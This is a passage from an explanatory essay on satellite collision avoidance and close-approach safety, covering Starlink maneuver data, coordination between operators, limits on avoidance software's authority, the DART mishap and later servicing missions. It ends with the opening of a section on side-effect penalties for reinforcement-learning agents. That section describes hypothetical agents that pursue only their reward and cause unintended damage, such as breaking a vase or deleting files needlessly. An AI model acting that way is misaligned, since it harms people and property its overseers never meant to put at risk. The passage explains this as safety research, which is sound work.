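The main public record of automated avoidance is a report that SpaceX (2026) filed on 1 July with the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses Starlink in the United States. Starlink satellites made 207,152 maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026. First-generation satellites made 65,137 of these, a rate of about 36 per satellite per year, and second-generation satellites made 142,015, a rate of about 46. SpaceX uses a collision probability (Pc) threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and also applies miss-distance criteria that it does not specify.

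Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance maneuvers in the previous six months. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues report just over 25,000 for the six months to May 2023, when Starlink had about 4,000 satellites. It now has more than 10,000, and maneuvers per satellite have more than tripled.

Part of that rise may come from SpaceX's own caution, since the company says it now uses an even more conservative threshold than before. Suppose that misses are spread evenly over the conjunction plane and the forecast error is S in both directions. An operator with threshold T will then move whenever the estimated miss falls inside a circle of area

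2πS² ln(Pmax/T)

where Pmax is the highest Pc that the data allow. For two objects with a combined radius of 10 m and an error of 141 m, lowering T from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ makes the circle 2.8 times as large. With an error of 500 m, it becomes 9.4 times as large. The same traffic would therefore produce several times as many maneuvers. A count of passes above a fixed Pc would be a better measure of danger, but SpaceX's report doesn't include one.

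In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, Lewis expects Starlink satellites to have made a million maneuvers in total as early as June 2027. If each maneuver left a one-in-a-million risk of collision, as he estimates, the chance of at least one collision would be 63%. His estimate is probably too high, because it is above SpaceX's threshold. If the average risk were one in ten million, the chance would be about 10%.

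SpaceX also reports 22 passes in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended, or about one for every 9,400 maneuvers. In 12 of them, radar tracking of the other object was too inconsistent. Five involved newly launched satellites, and two involved maneuvering satellites whose operators had shared an inaccurate plan or none. In the other three, the warning arrived too late because Space-Track, the website that distributes the squadron's messages, was down. SpaceX says none of the failures came from a broken thruster or an error by the onboard program. But the company is assessing its own system, and its count would not include a dangerous pass that nobody detected.

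The filing lists many complaints about other operators' data. Many operators don't share their planned paths, and others stop sharing them for long periods or announce a maneuver too late for anyone to screen it. Some upload physically implausible paths, such as a suborbital one for a satellite in a stable circular orbit. Others give covariances that are far too small.

SpaceX says Chinese and Russian operators often share neither plans nor contact details. Five of the ten objects that caused the most Starlink maneuvers were Chinese, but they accounted for only 3.4% of all Starlink maneuvers. Bela, in *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink*, reports a similar pattern for the previous six months, when seven Chinese objects in the top 20 caused 3,732 maneuvers, or 2.5% of the total.

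### When both satellites can move

Debris stays on a fairly predictable path, but another working satellite may also maneuver. A burn of 1 cm/s along the direction of travel shifts a satellite by about 1.3 km after 12 hours, so it reaches the crossing point slightly earlier or later. If two satellites on a collision course both delay their arrival by a tenth of a second, they will still collide. If each operator's software chooses at random between arriving early and arriving late, the two maneuvers will cancel out half the time.

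A routine burn can also invalidate another operator's forecast. According to Hejduk and colleagues, a Starlink satellite typically carries out a maneuver within about five hours of finalizing it, while the squadron screens paths only every eight hours. An operator that relies on the squadron may not learn about the burn until it is over. If both fleets plan at such short notice, one satellite can dodge into the path the other has just chosen.

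Backup rules can conflict too. Starcloud, which plans to put data centers in orbit, says in its license application that its satellites will take responsibility for moving when coordination isn't possible. SpaceX promises the same for Starlink when it cannot reach another operator. Either promise works well if the other satellite stays on course, but if the two companies couldn't reach each other, both satellites might move.

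Human coordination has failed in more ordinary ways. In August 2019, a Starlink satellite was due to pass close to Aeolus, ESA's wind-measuring satellite. Borowitz and colleagues recount that ESA asked SpaceX about a week ahead whether it planned to move. SpaceX said no, because the chance of a collision was only about 1 in 50,000. When the estimate later passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, ESA contacted SpaceX again, got no answer and moved Aeolus. SpaceX said afterward that a bug in its messaging system had kept its staff from seeing the later messages.

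Operators may also disagree about whether there was any danger. After a Starlink satellite passed close to one owned by the internet company OneWeb in 2021, OneWeb said SpaceX had switched off its automatic avoidance system so that OneWeb could maneuver. SpaceX denied this and said the satellites had never been at risk of colliding. SatNews (2021) points out that both companies may have been sincere, since four organizations were tracking the satellites and got different collision probabilities. The same year, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites. The United States replied that it had not calculated a significant probability of collision and knew of no attempt by China to contact SpaceX or American officials beforehand.

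A close pass in December 2025 exposed a gap in the screening of new satellites. On 10 December, the Chinese company CAS Space launched a Kinetica 1 rocket carrying nine satellites. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, wrote on X that one of them had come within about 200 m of a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 km, and that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated with the operators of satellites already in orbit. CAS Space replied that it had chosen its launch window to avoid known objects, and that if the pass had happened, it came nearly 48 hours after the satellites left the rocket, after the launch mission had ended.

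Both accounts could be true. Launch screening ends before the squadron has catalogued the new satellites, and cataloguing can take from a day to several weeks. SpaceX's filing lists three close passes with satellites from the Kinetica launch in which Starlink could not reduce the risk. SpaceX releases its own satellites at around 300 km, below most other working spacecraft, and uploads their predicted paths as soon as it can.

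### Deciding who moves

One solution is a fixed right of way. Dickey (2023) proposes adapting some of the international rules that ships follow to avoid collisions. Borowitz and colleagues simulated a year of traffic among 5,824 satellites under five rules based on mass, type of owner or country. The total number of maneuvers varied little, from about 9,500 to 10,200, but which satellites made them depended heavily on the rule. University satellites made 207 maneuvers when the lighter satellite had to move and none when the heavier one did. Making the heavier satellite move also used more fuel overall, largely because some older satellites have inefficient thrusters.

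The simulation assumed that every satellite could maneuver and that every operator knew and obeyed the rule. Borowitz and colleagues found that even basic information about mass and ownership was sometimes missing or contradictory. Two operators with different figures for mass could both follow the rule and each conclude that the other should move.

NASA and SpaceX have a simpler agreement, under which SpaceX always moves out of the way. NASA announces its own maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead and then keeps to the plan. Hejduk and colleagues say this works well. It would be hard to extend to several large fleets that all plan at short notice, because it requires one side to do all the maneuvering and the other to give up changing course quickly.

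SpaceX divides responsibility by time when other satellites pass through Starlink's orbits. The other operator is responsible well before the closest approach, and SpaceX takes over nearer the time. If the other satellite doesn't move enough, Starlink can still respond. The operators have this backup without discussing every pass, as long as the other satellite doesn't make an unannounced burn after the handover. Outside such agreements, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months.

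Operators can also share their plans as they make them. NASA and SpaceX designed a service for this because Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites that plan their own maneuvers, flies close to Starlink's orbits. The service compares each new path with everyone else's in less than a minute. It lists dangerous passes on a shared board, where each operator can claim responsibility, refuse it or leave the entry blank. An operator that claims a pass promises to move, and the other should then stay on course. If an operator refuses, the other knows to act.

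The designers first considered accepting only paths that created no dangerous passes. They dropped the idea because whoever updated a path last would have to move, so an operator could avoid moving by updating less often. The shared board has a similar weakness, because an operator that needs only 12 hours' notice can wait until one that needs 24 hours has to claim the pass.

NASA reports that in the test, Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the maneuver itself. NASA doesn't say how many passes the test covered or how many attempts failed. The plan was to use passes well below the normal risk threshold, with people watching and ready to stop the system, and to handle any serious case by hand. The test therefore shows that two automated fleets can agree on who moves, but it is weak evidence of how reliably they would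 do so in heavy traffic or during a fault.

SmallSat News (2026) reported in August that SpaceX was opening Stargaze's screening service to other operators, who must submit their satellites' positions and planned paths. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) notes that the plan depends on cooperation from SpaceX's rivals. Lewis thinks the only safe arrangement is to keep constellations in orbits that don't cross, though he recognizes that the first company to occupy an altitude would then keep everyone else out.

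International law also relies on operators talking to each other. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires consultation before an activity that might cause harmful interference. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, argues that automated systems decide too fast for this and that the law should recognize instant consultation between machines. Starlink satellites usually plan a maneuver hours before the burn, so they have more time than the "split-second" decisions he describes would allow. Computers can exchange plans in that time if their owners have agreed how.

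### How much authority to give the software

Even if two operators agree on which satellite should move, they may not want software to make every kind of maneuver without approval. In *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (2026), Burak Oktenli argues that a program that moves a satellite whenever the collision probability (Pc) crosses a threshold treats a measurement as an order. Two passes with the same Pc may call for different responses if one involves old data, a crewed spacecraft or a satellite that is almost out of fuel.

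Oktenli would separate the evidence about a close pass, the choice of response, and the rules on what the software may do without human approval. Small, reversible adjustments could be approved in advance, while large maneuvers or those near protected regions would need stronger evidence or a person's consent. He also wants the software's authority to narrow when data get older, models disagree or operators lose contact, and not to expand because time is short.

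The mathematics of Pc partly supports this. Suppose the combined radius is 10 m, the estimated miss is 200 m, and a burn would increase it to 700 m. If the error is 141 m, the burn cuts Pc by a factor of more than 70,000. If the error is 1,000 m, the burn cuts Pc by only about a fifth, and reducing Pc tenfold would take an estimated miss of about 2.2 km. When the data are poor, a burn must be large to reduce Pc much, which uses more fuel and disturbs more of the surrounding traffic, so another observation may be worth more than a maneuver.

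But waiting can be more dangerous. SpaceX describes a case from late 2025 in which a Starlink satellite and another satellite were forecast to miss each other by about 9 km until five hours before the pass. The other satellite then maneuvered without its operator sharing the plan, and the forecast distance fell to about 60 m. The Starlink satellite responded within an hour of Stargaze detecting the change. SpaceX says the response might have failed if a person had needed to approve it.

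The company has an interest in defending its system, and an engineer on call could perhaps have approved that one burn in time. But reviewing all 1,138 of Starlink's daily maneuvers, at ten minutes each, would take about 190 hours of work a day. Tired or hurried reviewers would probably approve almost everything.

Slow review can also do more harm than good. Suppose the software chooses a harmful maneuver once in 1,000 passes, and a reviewer stops every harmful maneuver but responds too late for any maneuver in one pass out of 50. Review is worthwhile only if a harmful maneuver is, on average, more than 20 times as likely to end in a collision as a missed maneuver.

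The late-2025 pass met several of Oktenli's conditions for reducing the software's authority. Earlier forecasts had become useless, and the other operator was not sharing its intentions. A rule that blocked maneuvers in those conditions would have left the satellite on a dangerous path. In such cases, Oktenli would still let the software carry out the safest response that people have already authorized for poor data.

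A designer could apply his principle by narrowing the choice of maneuvers as data get worse, while keeping at least one way to avoid a collision. The software might first cancel routine burns, ask for more tracking and alert a person. If nobody replied by the last moment when a burn would still help, it could check an approved burn of limited size against nearby objects, carry it out and send the new path to other operators. Learning agents that ask people for help also need a safe fallback in case the answer comes too late, and doing nothing is not always safe for a satellite on a possible collision course.

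### Failures that affect a whole fleet

Approval rules offer little protection if the same fault stops thousands of satellites from following them. If each satellite in a fleet of 10,000 independently has a 1% chance of failing, about 100 will fail, and rarely many more or fewer. If one software fault instead has a 1% chance of disabling them all, the average is still 100, but the operator usually loses control of none and occasionally loses control of the whole fleet. A spare computer on each satellite doesn't help if it runs the same faulty program.

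On 24 July 2025, a fault in SpaceX's internal software interrupted internet service across much of the Starlink network for about two and a half hours. That was a communications failure, and SpaceX reported no extended system-wide outage of collision avoidance between December 2025 and May 2026. But with the CRASH Clock at 2.5 days in May 2026, even a few hours without avoidance across low Earth orbit would carry a real risk of collision.

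Solar storms can disable many satellites at once and make forecasts less reliable for the rest. In February 2022, a storm increased the drag on 49 Starlink satellites that SpaceX had just released at about 210 km. SpaceX put them into a safe mode in which they flew edge-on to the air, but most could not leave that mode in time to climb, and 38 were lost. They were low enough to burn up quickly, whereas at 800 km they would have remained in orbit as long-lasting debris.

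During a storm, software can also make too many maneuvers. Hejduk and colleagues warn that routine updates to predicted paths will reveal many new conflicts, even when no burns are planned. Each avoidance maneuver changes the forecasts for nearby satellites and can trigger another. A fleet may need a storm plan that suspends unnecessary burns, saves maneuvers for the most dangerous passes, and limits how many neighboring satellites can move at once.

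An operator can reduce the risk from software faults by installing each update on a few satellites first and waiting long enough for problems to appear. It can also keep a simpler avoidance program, written separately, that takes over if the main one stops working. Satellites should carry enough recent data to avoid known objects for a while without contact from the ground, although forecasts based on that data will become less accurate by the hour. Orbits that keep satellites apart without regular burns would give engineers more time to restore control.

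Reliance on shared traffic services is another weakness that operators have in common. The Space-Track outage contributed to three of Starlink's 22 failures to reduce risk, and a wider or longer outage could affect many operators at once. Stargaze would provide a second source of warnings, but its sensors are on Starlink satellites. If a fault disabled that fleet, other operators could lose some of their tracking data at the same time as thousands of Starlink satellites stopped avoiding collisions.

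## Approaching another spacecraft so that a failure does not cause contact

Some missions bring spacecraft together on purpose. Clearing large dead objects from the higher orbits would require dozens of these approaches a year. Engineers call the approaching craft the chaser and the other one the target. They close slowly, so a collision wouldn't create a debris cloud like the one in 2009, but it could disable either craft, break pieces off or set the target tumbling. Designers therefore try to ensure that a failure at any moment doesn't make the two collide.

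### From far approach to capture

An approach usually has the following phases, with hold points between them where the chaser waits for a decision to continue.

| Phase | What the chaser does | Way out if something fails |
|---|---|---|
| Far approach | Closes from hundreds of kilometres, using satellite navigation and ground tracking | Stop maneuvering, if the current path misses the target |
| Inspection | Watches or circles the target from tens of metres away | Stay on a safe path or drift off |
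| Last hold | Waits for a final go/no-go decision | Wait or retreat |
| Final approach | Flies down a narrow corridor to the docking port or grip point | Brake and retreat, if the thrusters work |
| Capture | Touches and grips the target | None that avoids contact |

At each hold, software or people on the ground check the sensors, thrusters, propellant, lighting and the target's motion. Waiting usually takes little propellant and leaves the spacecraft able to either continue or back away.

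The chaser can no longer back out without contact once the gap is shorter than its stopping distance. That distance is vt + v²/(2a), where v is the closing speed, t is the delay before the thrusters fire, and a is the deceleration. A 500 kg chaser with 1.2 N of thrust can slow down by 2.4 mm/s every second. With a two-second delay, it needs 0.6 m to stop from 5 cm/s and 8.7 m to stop from 20 cm/s.

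Contact pushes the target, and no later command can undo that push. A successful docking, however, can be reversed. ASDNews' *NGC Achieves 1st-Ever Undocking Between 2 Commercial Spacecraft in Geosynchronous Orbit* (2025) reports that MEV-1, a Northrop Grumman servicing craft, undocked from the communications satellite Intelsat 901 after keeping it in service for five years.

### How two nearby spacecraft move

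Orbital motion makes a chaser drift in ways that a pilot used to aircraft or boats would not expect. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which date from 1960, describe this drift for a target in a circular orbit. Wijayatunga, Guinane and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomous, End-to-End, Convex-Based Framework for Close-Range Rendezvous*, use them in this form:

ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + aₓ

ÿ = −2nẋ + aᵧ

z̈ = −n²z + a_z

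Here x is the chaser's height above the target, y is its distance ahead along the orbit, and z is its distance to the side. Dots mean rates of change, the three a terms are the acceleration from the thrusters, and n is 2π/T, where T is the time for one orbit. If the thrusters are off, the solution is

x(t) = (4 − 3 cos nt)x₀ + (sin nt)ẋ₀/n + 2(1 − cos nt)ẏ₀/n

y(t) = y₀ + 6(sin nt − nt)x₀ − 2(1 − cos nt)ẋ₀/n + (4 sin nt − 3nt)ẏ₀/n

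z(t) = z₀ cos nt + (sin nt)ż₀/n

where the subscript 0 marks the starting values. After one full orbit the sines are 0 and the cosines are 1. The chaser is then back at its original height and sideways distance, but its position along the orbit has changed by

−12πx₀ − 3Tẏ₀

In a 95-minute (5,700-second) orbit, an along-track velocity error of 1 cm/s shifts the chaser by 3 × 5,700 × 0.01 = 171 m per orbit. A chaser that is slightly too fast climbs into a higher, slower orbit and falls behind, while one that is slightly too slow sinks and moves ahead.

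A chaser waiting 171 m behind its target with a backward velocity error of 1 cm/s would hit the target one orbit later. With the same error, a chaser starting 50 m behind would pass about 33 m below the target after 39 minutes, so the closer hold point is safer in this case.

The last formulas also show why pushing in some directions is a poor way to escape. A chaser at rest behind its target that pushes itself straight up or down returns to the same place after one orbit, and one that pushes itself sideways returns after half an orbit. To move away permanently, it needs some velocity along the track.

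The equations leave out air drag. *SSA observation campaign of the ELSA-d mission* (Lidtke, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports that turning a chaser to face the Sun changed its drag enough to alter its predicted path significantly.

### Paths that stay clear without thrust

Nobody knows a chaser's exact starting position and velocity, so designers have to show that its path is passively safe for the whole range of likely errors. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Down, Plaks and colleagues, 2026) defines passive safety as statistical assurance of avoiding a collision despite a complete loss of control. Down, Plaks and colleagues wrote the onboard guidance for CAPSTONE 02, a planned NASA test of autonomous rendezvous near the Moon, where signals take longer to arrive and the orbits are unstable.

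Designers also define a keep-out zone around the target that the chaser may enter only through an approach corridor. In the simulations by Wijayatunga and colleagues, the zone is a sphere 15 m in radius, and the corridor is a cone whose sides are angled 10 degrees from the docking axis.

Outside the zone, the chaser can follow a safety ellipse, which circles the target's path without crossing it. If ẏ₀ = −2nx₀, the drift along the orbit disappears. The planner can then time the up-and-down and sideways motions so that

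x = A sin nt and z = B cos nt

The chaser is farthest to the side when it is level with the target, and highest or lowest when it is directly above or below. Its distance from the target's path is √(A² sin² nt + B² cos² nt), which never falls below the smaller of A and B. If both are 100 m, a 1 cm/s error in along-track velocity makes the chaser drift 171 m per orbit and changes its height by up to 36 m, but it stays at least 64 m from the target's path. Astroscale, a Japanese satellite-servicing company, used several safety ellipses, each closer than the last, to bring its ADRAS-J inspection craft from a couple of hundred kilometres away to within several hundred metres of a dead rocket stage.

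A hold point directly below the target can also be passively safe, because the chaser has to keep thrusting to stay there and falls away if the thrust stops. From 15 m below, it would sink to about 24 m below the target within ten minutes and be 565 m ahead of it after one orbit.

### DART

NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) spacecraft failed while its thrusters were working. It entered orbit on 15 April 2005 to approach and maneuver around MUBLCOM, an older American communications satellite. The 24-hour mission was meant to show full autonomy, so the designers gave the craft no way to receive commands. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes what went wrong.

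DART's navigation software estimated the craft's position and speed and compared the estimates with measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded the estimates and restarted from the main GPS receiver's readings. But that receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 m/s, so the new estimates soon drifted away from the measurements too. The software reset about once every three minutes, which is long enough for a velocity error of 0.6 m/s to produce a position error of 108 m.

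The receiver's error was a known bug, but the team never installed the fix. Most of them thought the software didn't use the velocity reading, and their simulator modeled the receiver's velocity readings as perfect. Late in development, they had also changed a setting called the gain, which made the software give its own estimates more weight than the measurements. They did not test the change properly because the launch was close. The investigators found that the original setting would have stopped the cycle of resets.

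The wrong estimates caused needless thruster firings, and DART used far more propellant than planned. People on the ground could see this but could do nothing about it.

Near the target, DART was supposed to switch from GPS to an optical sensor that could measure direction and, within 200 m, distance. The full switch required DART to pass through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 m, 200 m behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 m. The sensor kept supplying accurate directions but never the distance, so DART could aim straight at MUBLCOM without knowing how far away it was.

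The collision-avoidance function activated 83 seconds before impact. If DART was already moving at its final speed of 1.5 m/s, it was then about 125 m from MUBLCOM. But the function used the same navigation data as the guidance software, and at the moment of impact those data showed MUBLCOM 130 m away and DART retreating at 0.3 m/s.

Nearly four minutes later, DART calculated that it was almost out of propellant, although about 30% was left, and began its planned departure. Nobody yet knew about the collision. MUBLCOM survived without apparent damage and worked again after an automatic reset. According to *NASA Releases DART Accident Report Summary* (2006), the contact raised its orbit by 1.2 nautical miles (2.2 km). The $110 million mission met none of its 14 requirements for operating close to the target.

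A passively safe path would not have prevented the collision, because DART's thrusters kept pushing it toward MUBLCOM. A safety filter, which overrides dangerous commands, would also have failed if it had relied on the same navigation data. The investigators recommended that future craft have collision-avoidance sensors completely independent of the main navigation sensors, and that NASA set a minimum number of faults such craft must tolerate. They also wanted designers to study what happens when a component gives poor data, since DART's team had considered only components that stopped working altogether.

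Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told SpaceNews and other reporters that "there was not one single cause" and that removing any one of the faults would have prevented the accident. The mission team therefore had many chances to prevent it, but could not have found most of the faults with its simulations.

### Missions since DART

Northrop Grumman's two Mission Extension Vehicles, MEV-1 and MEV-2, are the clearest successes. Each docks with a communications satellite that is running out of fuel and takes over its maneuvering. Pyrak and Anderson's *Performance of Northrop Grumman’s Mission Extension Vehicle (MEV) RPO imagers at GEO* describes the three kinds of sensor the vehicles use to navigate: visible-light cameras, infrared cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Because they work differently, a fault in one kind is less likely to affect the others.

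MEV-1 docked on 25 February 2020 (Southwest Research Institute, 2020) in a disposal orbit outside the busy geostationary belt. MEV-2 docked in the belt itself in April 2021, with a satellite still serving customers. NASASpaceflight's *Mission Extension Vehicles succeed as Northrop Grumman works on future servicing/debris clean-up* (2021) shows the view from MEV-2's last stop, 15 m from the satellite. Drift is slower at geostationary altitude because an orbit takes a day. An along-track velocity error of 1 cm/s moves the chaser about 34 m in the first hour, compared with 135 m in low Earth orbit.

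Missions in low Earth orbit have had more trouble.

| Mission | Target | Closest approach | Main problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA-d (2022) | A small satellite launched with it | 159 m | Lost four of eight thrusters | Did not complete the autonomous capture |
| ADRAS-J (2024) | A dead rocket stage | 15 m | Unexpected changes in relative orientation | Completed its inspection |
| Link (2026) | NASA's Swift telescope | About 14 km | Lost two of three reaction wheels | Capture called off |

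ELSA-d was Astroscale's test of magnetic capture. After catching its small companion once, the chaser released it again in January 2022 to try a capture under autonomous control. Soon afterward, the chaser aborted the attempt and moved away. Astroscale later said that four of the eight thrusters no longer worked. In a presentation, Astroscale (2021) had promised full control after one thruster failure. Four failures look more like a shared fault than independent ones. The team used the remaining thrusters, air drag and natural variations in gravity to bring the chaser back from 1,700 km to within about 160 m of the companion, according to UKspace's *Astroscale’s ELSA-d mission successfully completes complex rendezvous operations*.

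ADRAS-J had a harder target, a three-ton rocket stage 11 m long that was not designed to be approached by other spacecraft. In June 2024 it was circling the stage at a distance of 50 m when its software detected a problem with its orientation and aborted after about a third of the circle. The software selects from several abort maneuvers based on the two craft's positions and motion (Astroscale, 2024). ADRAS-J later completed three fly-arounds. On 30 November it stopped about 15 m below the part of the stage that a later mission plans to grip, and held its position until another problem with its relative orientation caused an abort. It had not yet reached the "capture initiation point", where a robotic arm would start work (Astroscale, 2024).

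All three aborts avoided contact, which is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. A system whose aborts failed half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of three successful aborts in a row.

The Link spacecraft's 2026 mission ended long before any risk of contact. Foust (2026), in *Learning from a satellite servicing mission’s failure*, recounts that the American company Katalyst built Link in about a year to raise the orbit of NASA's Swift telescope before it fell back to Earth. Overheated electronics disabled the first reaction wheel, a spinning wheel used to turn the craft, because the flight software and hardware interacted in ways that ground tests had not shown. Engineers regained control with thrusters but used up the propellant needed to lift Swift, and on 19 August NASA and Katalyst called off the capture. Link still flew to within nine miles of Swift and photographed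 it, according to ABC News' *Rescue satellite gets close to NASA's doomed telescope* (2026).

Wall (2026), in *2 private spacecraft zoom within 650 feet of each other*, reported in September that two craft owned by the American company Impulse Space had passed within 650 feet (200 m) of each other. The Mission Robotic Vehicle, which NASA supported (NASA, 2026), launched on 21 July with two seven-jointed arms for inspecting, moving and upgrading old satellites. Brown (2026), in *The Mission Robotic Vehicle launched on July 21 with two seven-jointed arms*, estimates that its journey will take about a year, so it has not yet started work.

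### Targets that tumble

No robot had captured an uncontrolled satellite by September 2026 (SatNews, *No Robot Has Captured an Uncontrolled Satellite*, 2026). Many dead objects tumble, so the grip point moves and solar panels or antennas may sweep through the approach corridor. Astroscale planned for ELSA-d to capture its companion satellite while it tumbled, according to Harwell Campus, but the thruster failures prevented the simpler capture that was to come first.

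To stay in front of a grip point that rotates at a rate ω, a chaser at distance r from the target's centre has to move sideways at ωr and accelerate inward at ω²r. At 15 m, the 500 kg chaser with 1.2 N of thrust can keep up only if the target turns more slowly than about 0.7 degrees per second, or once every eight minutes. If the thrust fails, the chaser flies off in a straight line at first, but if it leaves straight up, straight down or at right angles to the orbital plane, its orbit will bring it back to the same area within 95 minutes.

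The software must also work out how the target is moving before it can plan. Albee describes a research program called TRACE that observes the target while building a map of it, plans a path to the predicted position of the grip point, and then follows that path while allowing for errors. Conings and Mooij (2025), in *Integrated Guidance, Navigation, and Control System Design for Active Debris Removal*, designed a complete system for the final approach to a tumbling object, but noted that the first mission to remove debris had yet to launch.

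CORTEX, a program by Wijayatunga and colleagues, is designed mainly to recover from errors during the approach. It finds a path by convex optimization, a method for problems in which any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. This makes the calculation fast and predictable, and the researchers argue that the program's behavior is easier to verify than a learned controller's. Neural networks process the camera images but don't choose the path.

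CORTEX first plans a flight around the target and a final approach, adding waits so that both take place in sunlight. The plan assumes 20% less thrust than the chaser has, a keep-out sphere 20% wider than the real one and a corridor half as wide. During the flight, CORTEX calculates new thrust commands every 30 seconds. If the chaser crosses one of the stricter limits or strays too far from the plan, it stops and calculates a new path, which takes about half a minute on a laptop. If it crosses one of the real limits, it aborts.

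The researchers ran 100 simulations with large errors in thrust and navigation and occasional missed burns. The chaser replanned in 12 and aborted in 8, and final position errors in the completed dockings averaged about 3 cm. They also tested a simplified version with a craft that floated on air above a granite table. In eight trials with deliberate faults, the craft recovered five times and aborted three.

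*An Artificial CORTEX to Guide Satellite Rescue Missions* (Gough, 2026) presented the program in November as a way to reach thousands of dead satellites, but the tests support a narrower conclusion. The docking axis stayed fixed, so the target was not tumbling, and the table allowed movement in only two dimensions. An external motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the trials did not test whether the craft's own cameras could mislead it, as DART's navigation misled that spacecraft.

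The abort also begins only after the chaser has crossed a real limit, and it needs working thrusters to stop the chaser and take it to an ellipse around the target. That ellipse extends 37.5 m ahead of and behind the target but only about 19 m above and below it. Wijayatunga and colleagues call it passively safe, but their conditions include no sideways motion, so the chaser crosses the target's path twice per orbit. If the chaser entered the ellipse 37.5 m ahead with an along-track velocity error of 1 mm/s, it could come within 3.5 m of the target's centre after two orbits. Adding sideways motion, as in a safety ellipse, would largely remove this danger.

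### Where passive safety stops helping

A chaser that has to touch its target must at some point be on a path that leads to it. How long it can put this off depends on its speed. For an approach from directly below, the Clohessy-Wiltshire solution shows that a chaser whose thrust fails will fall back before it reaches the target's height if its closing speed is less than

√7 × n × d

where d is the distance below the target's centre. In a 95-minute orbit that is 4.4 cm/s at 15 m, but only 3 mm/s at 1 m. An approach that slowed down in proportion to the distance would never arrive, so the last metres depend on working thrusters and correct data. The formula also treats the target as a point. A target several metres across reduces the margin.

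A fragile target limits how a chaser can retreat. To back straight away, the chaser has to fire its thrusters toward the target, and the exhaust can damage solar panels or set the target spinning. In the final approach, CORTEX forbids thrust within 20 degrees of that direction. The quickest way to avoid contact may harm the target without touching it, so designers need to decide in advance which risk to accept at each distance. Inspecting the target helps with this decision. For example, ADRAS-J's fly-arounds showed no major damage to the part of the rocket stage that the later mission is meant to grip.

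An abort can also create a new close approach. A burn of 10 cm/s along the track changes the chaser's height by up to 360 m and makes it drift 1.7 km per orbit, or about 26 km in a day. After ELSA-d's abort in January 2022, Astroscale did not immediately know the size, direction or time of the burn, and the public catalogue mixed up the two craft. Three weeks later, the returning chaser passed 1.9 km above the smaller satellite, and radars temporarily lost track of the satellite. Lidtke and colleagues warn that such gaps could increase the risk of collision when the target is a dead object that cannot report its own position.

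Operators can reduce this risk by calculating the chaser's likely abort paths before each approach and checking them against the catalogue, as they do for planned avoidance maneuvers. If one path crosses other traffic, the chaser can wait at the hold point or use a different path. The chaser should also record any abort burn and transmit the details immediately, so that other operators don't rely on its old path.

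### Standards for close approach

The strictest established rules protect crews. A craft visiting the International Space Station needs permission to enter an ellipsoid 4 km long and 2 km wide around the station, and again to enter a keep-out sphere with a radius of 200 m. Until it begins its approach into the ellipsoid, it must be on a path that would stay outside for 24 hours, or about 15 orbits, without thrust. Over that time, each 1 cm/s of along-track velocity error can reduce clearance by about 2.6 km. Hazards that could kill the crew must also remain under control after any two failures.

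The Aerospace Corporation (2018) drew on the station's practice when it proposed general rules for close approaches. But according to an ESA study, rules from crewed flights are probably too restrictive for commercial servicing, where money is tighter, and agencies are still working out accepted safety standards for it. Servicing craft must demonstrate adequate safety, according to the study, both to prevent debris and to satisfy customers and insurers.

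The international standard ISO 24330 has covered rendezvous and servicing since 2022, but it mainly sets out principles for running such missions and leaves operators to choose the speeds, distances and fault tolerance for each one. An operator could follow it and still repeat DART's mistake of using one source of data for both guidance and collision avoidance. To prevent that, a regulator would have to require independent sensors, as the DART investigators recommended.

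ESA is also developing standard docking equipment. Its *New tests for rendezvous and docking interoperability* (2026) describes laboratory trials of two camera systems that would guide a chaser from hundreds of metres away to within a few centimetres. Standard ports would make future satellites easier to approach and grip, but the dead rocket stages that pose much of the long-term risk were launched without them.

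## Adding a penalty for irreversible change to an agent's objective

Rules for close approach cover hazards that engineers have already thought of. A designer who trains software by reinforcement learning also has to consider hazards no one has anticipated, because the agent pursues only its reward. Suppose a satellite's program earns a point for each day of service and loses a little for each burn. That reward doesn't account for the debris a collision would leave for other operators.

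A designer cannot list every kind of damage an agent might do and add a penalty for each. Krakovna and colleagues mention a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, and a program that deletes files unnecessarily while removing a virus. Researchers have therefore tried to write one general penalty for changing the environment, which would also cover damage that nobody thought to list.

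Some tasks require irreversible changes, so the penalty should discourage them without banning them. An agent making an omelette, for example, has to break eggs. A large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, so the agent breaks the eggs but walks around a vase in its path.

### Four ways to measure change

In the general form, the agent receives at each step

r(s, a) − β × d(s′; b)

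where s′ is the state it reaches, b is the baseline state with which the measure compares s′, d is the size of the deviation, and β is the weight. The designer has to choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight.

The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, which is usually the state in which the agent started:

d(s′; b) = 1 − R(s′; b)

R is the reachability defined for the three-state satellite. Without discounting, this unreachability is 0 if the agent can certainly return and 1 if it has no way back. Any damage after the first irreversible step therefore does not increase the penalty.

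Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed to solve this problem, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s′; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and an action makes four of them permanently unreachable. The undiscounted penalty is 0.4. With a weight of 20, the penalty becomes 8, so the agent takes the action for a task gain of 10 but not for a gain of 5.

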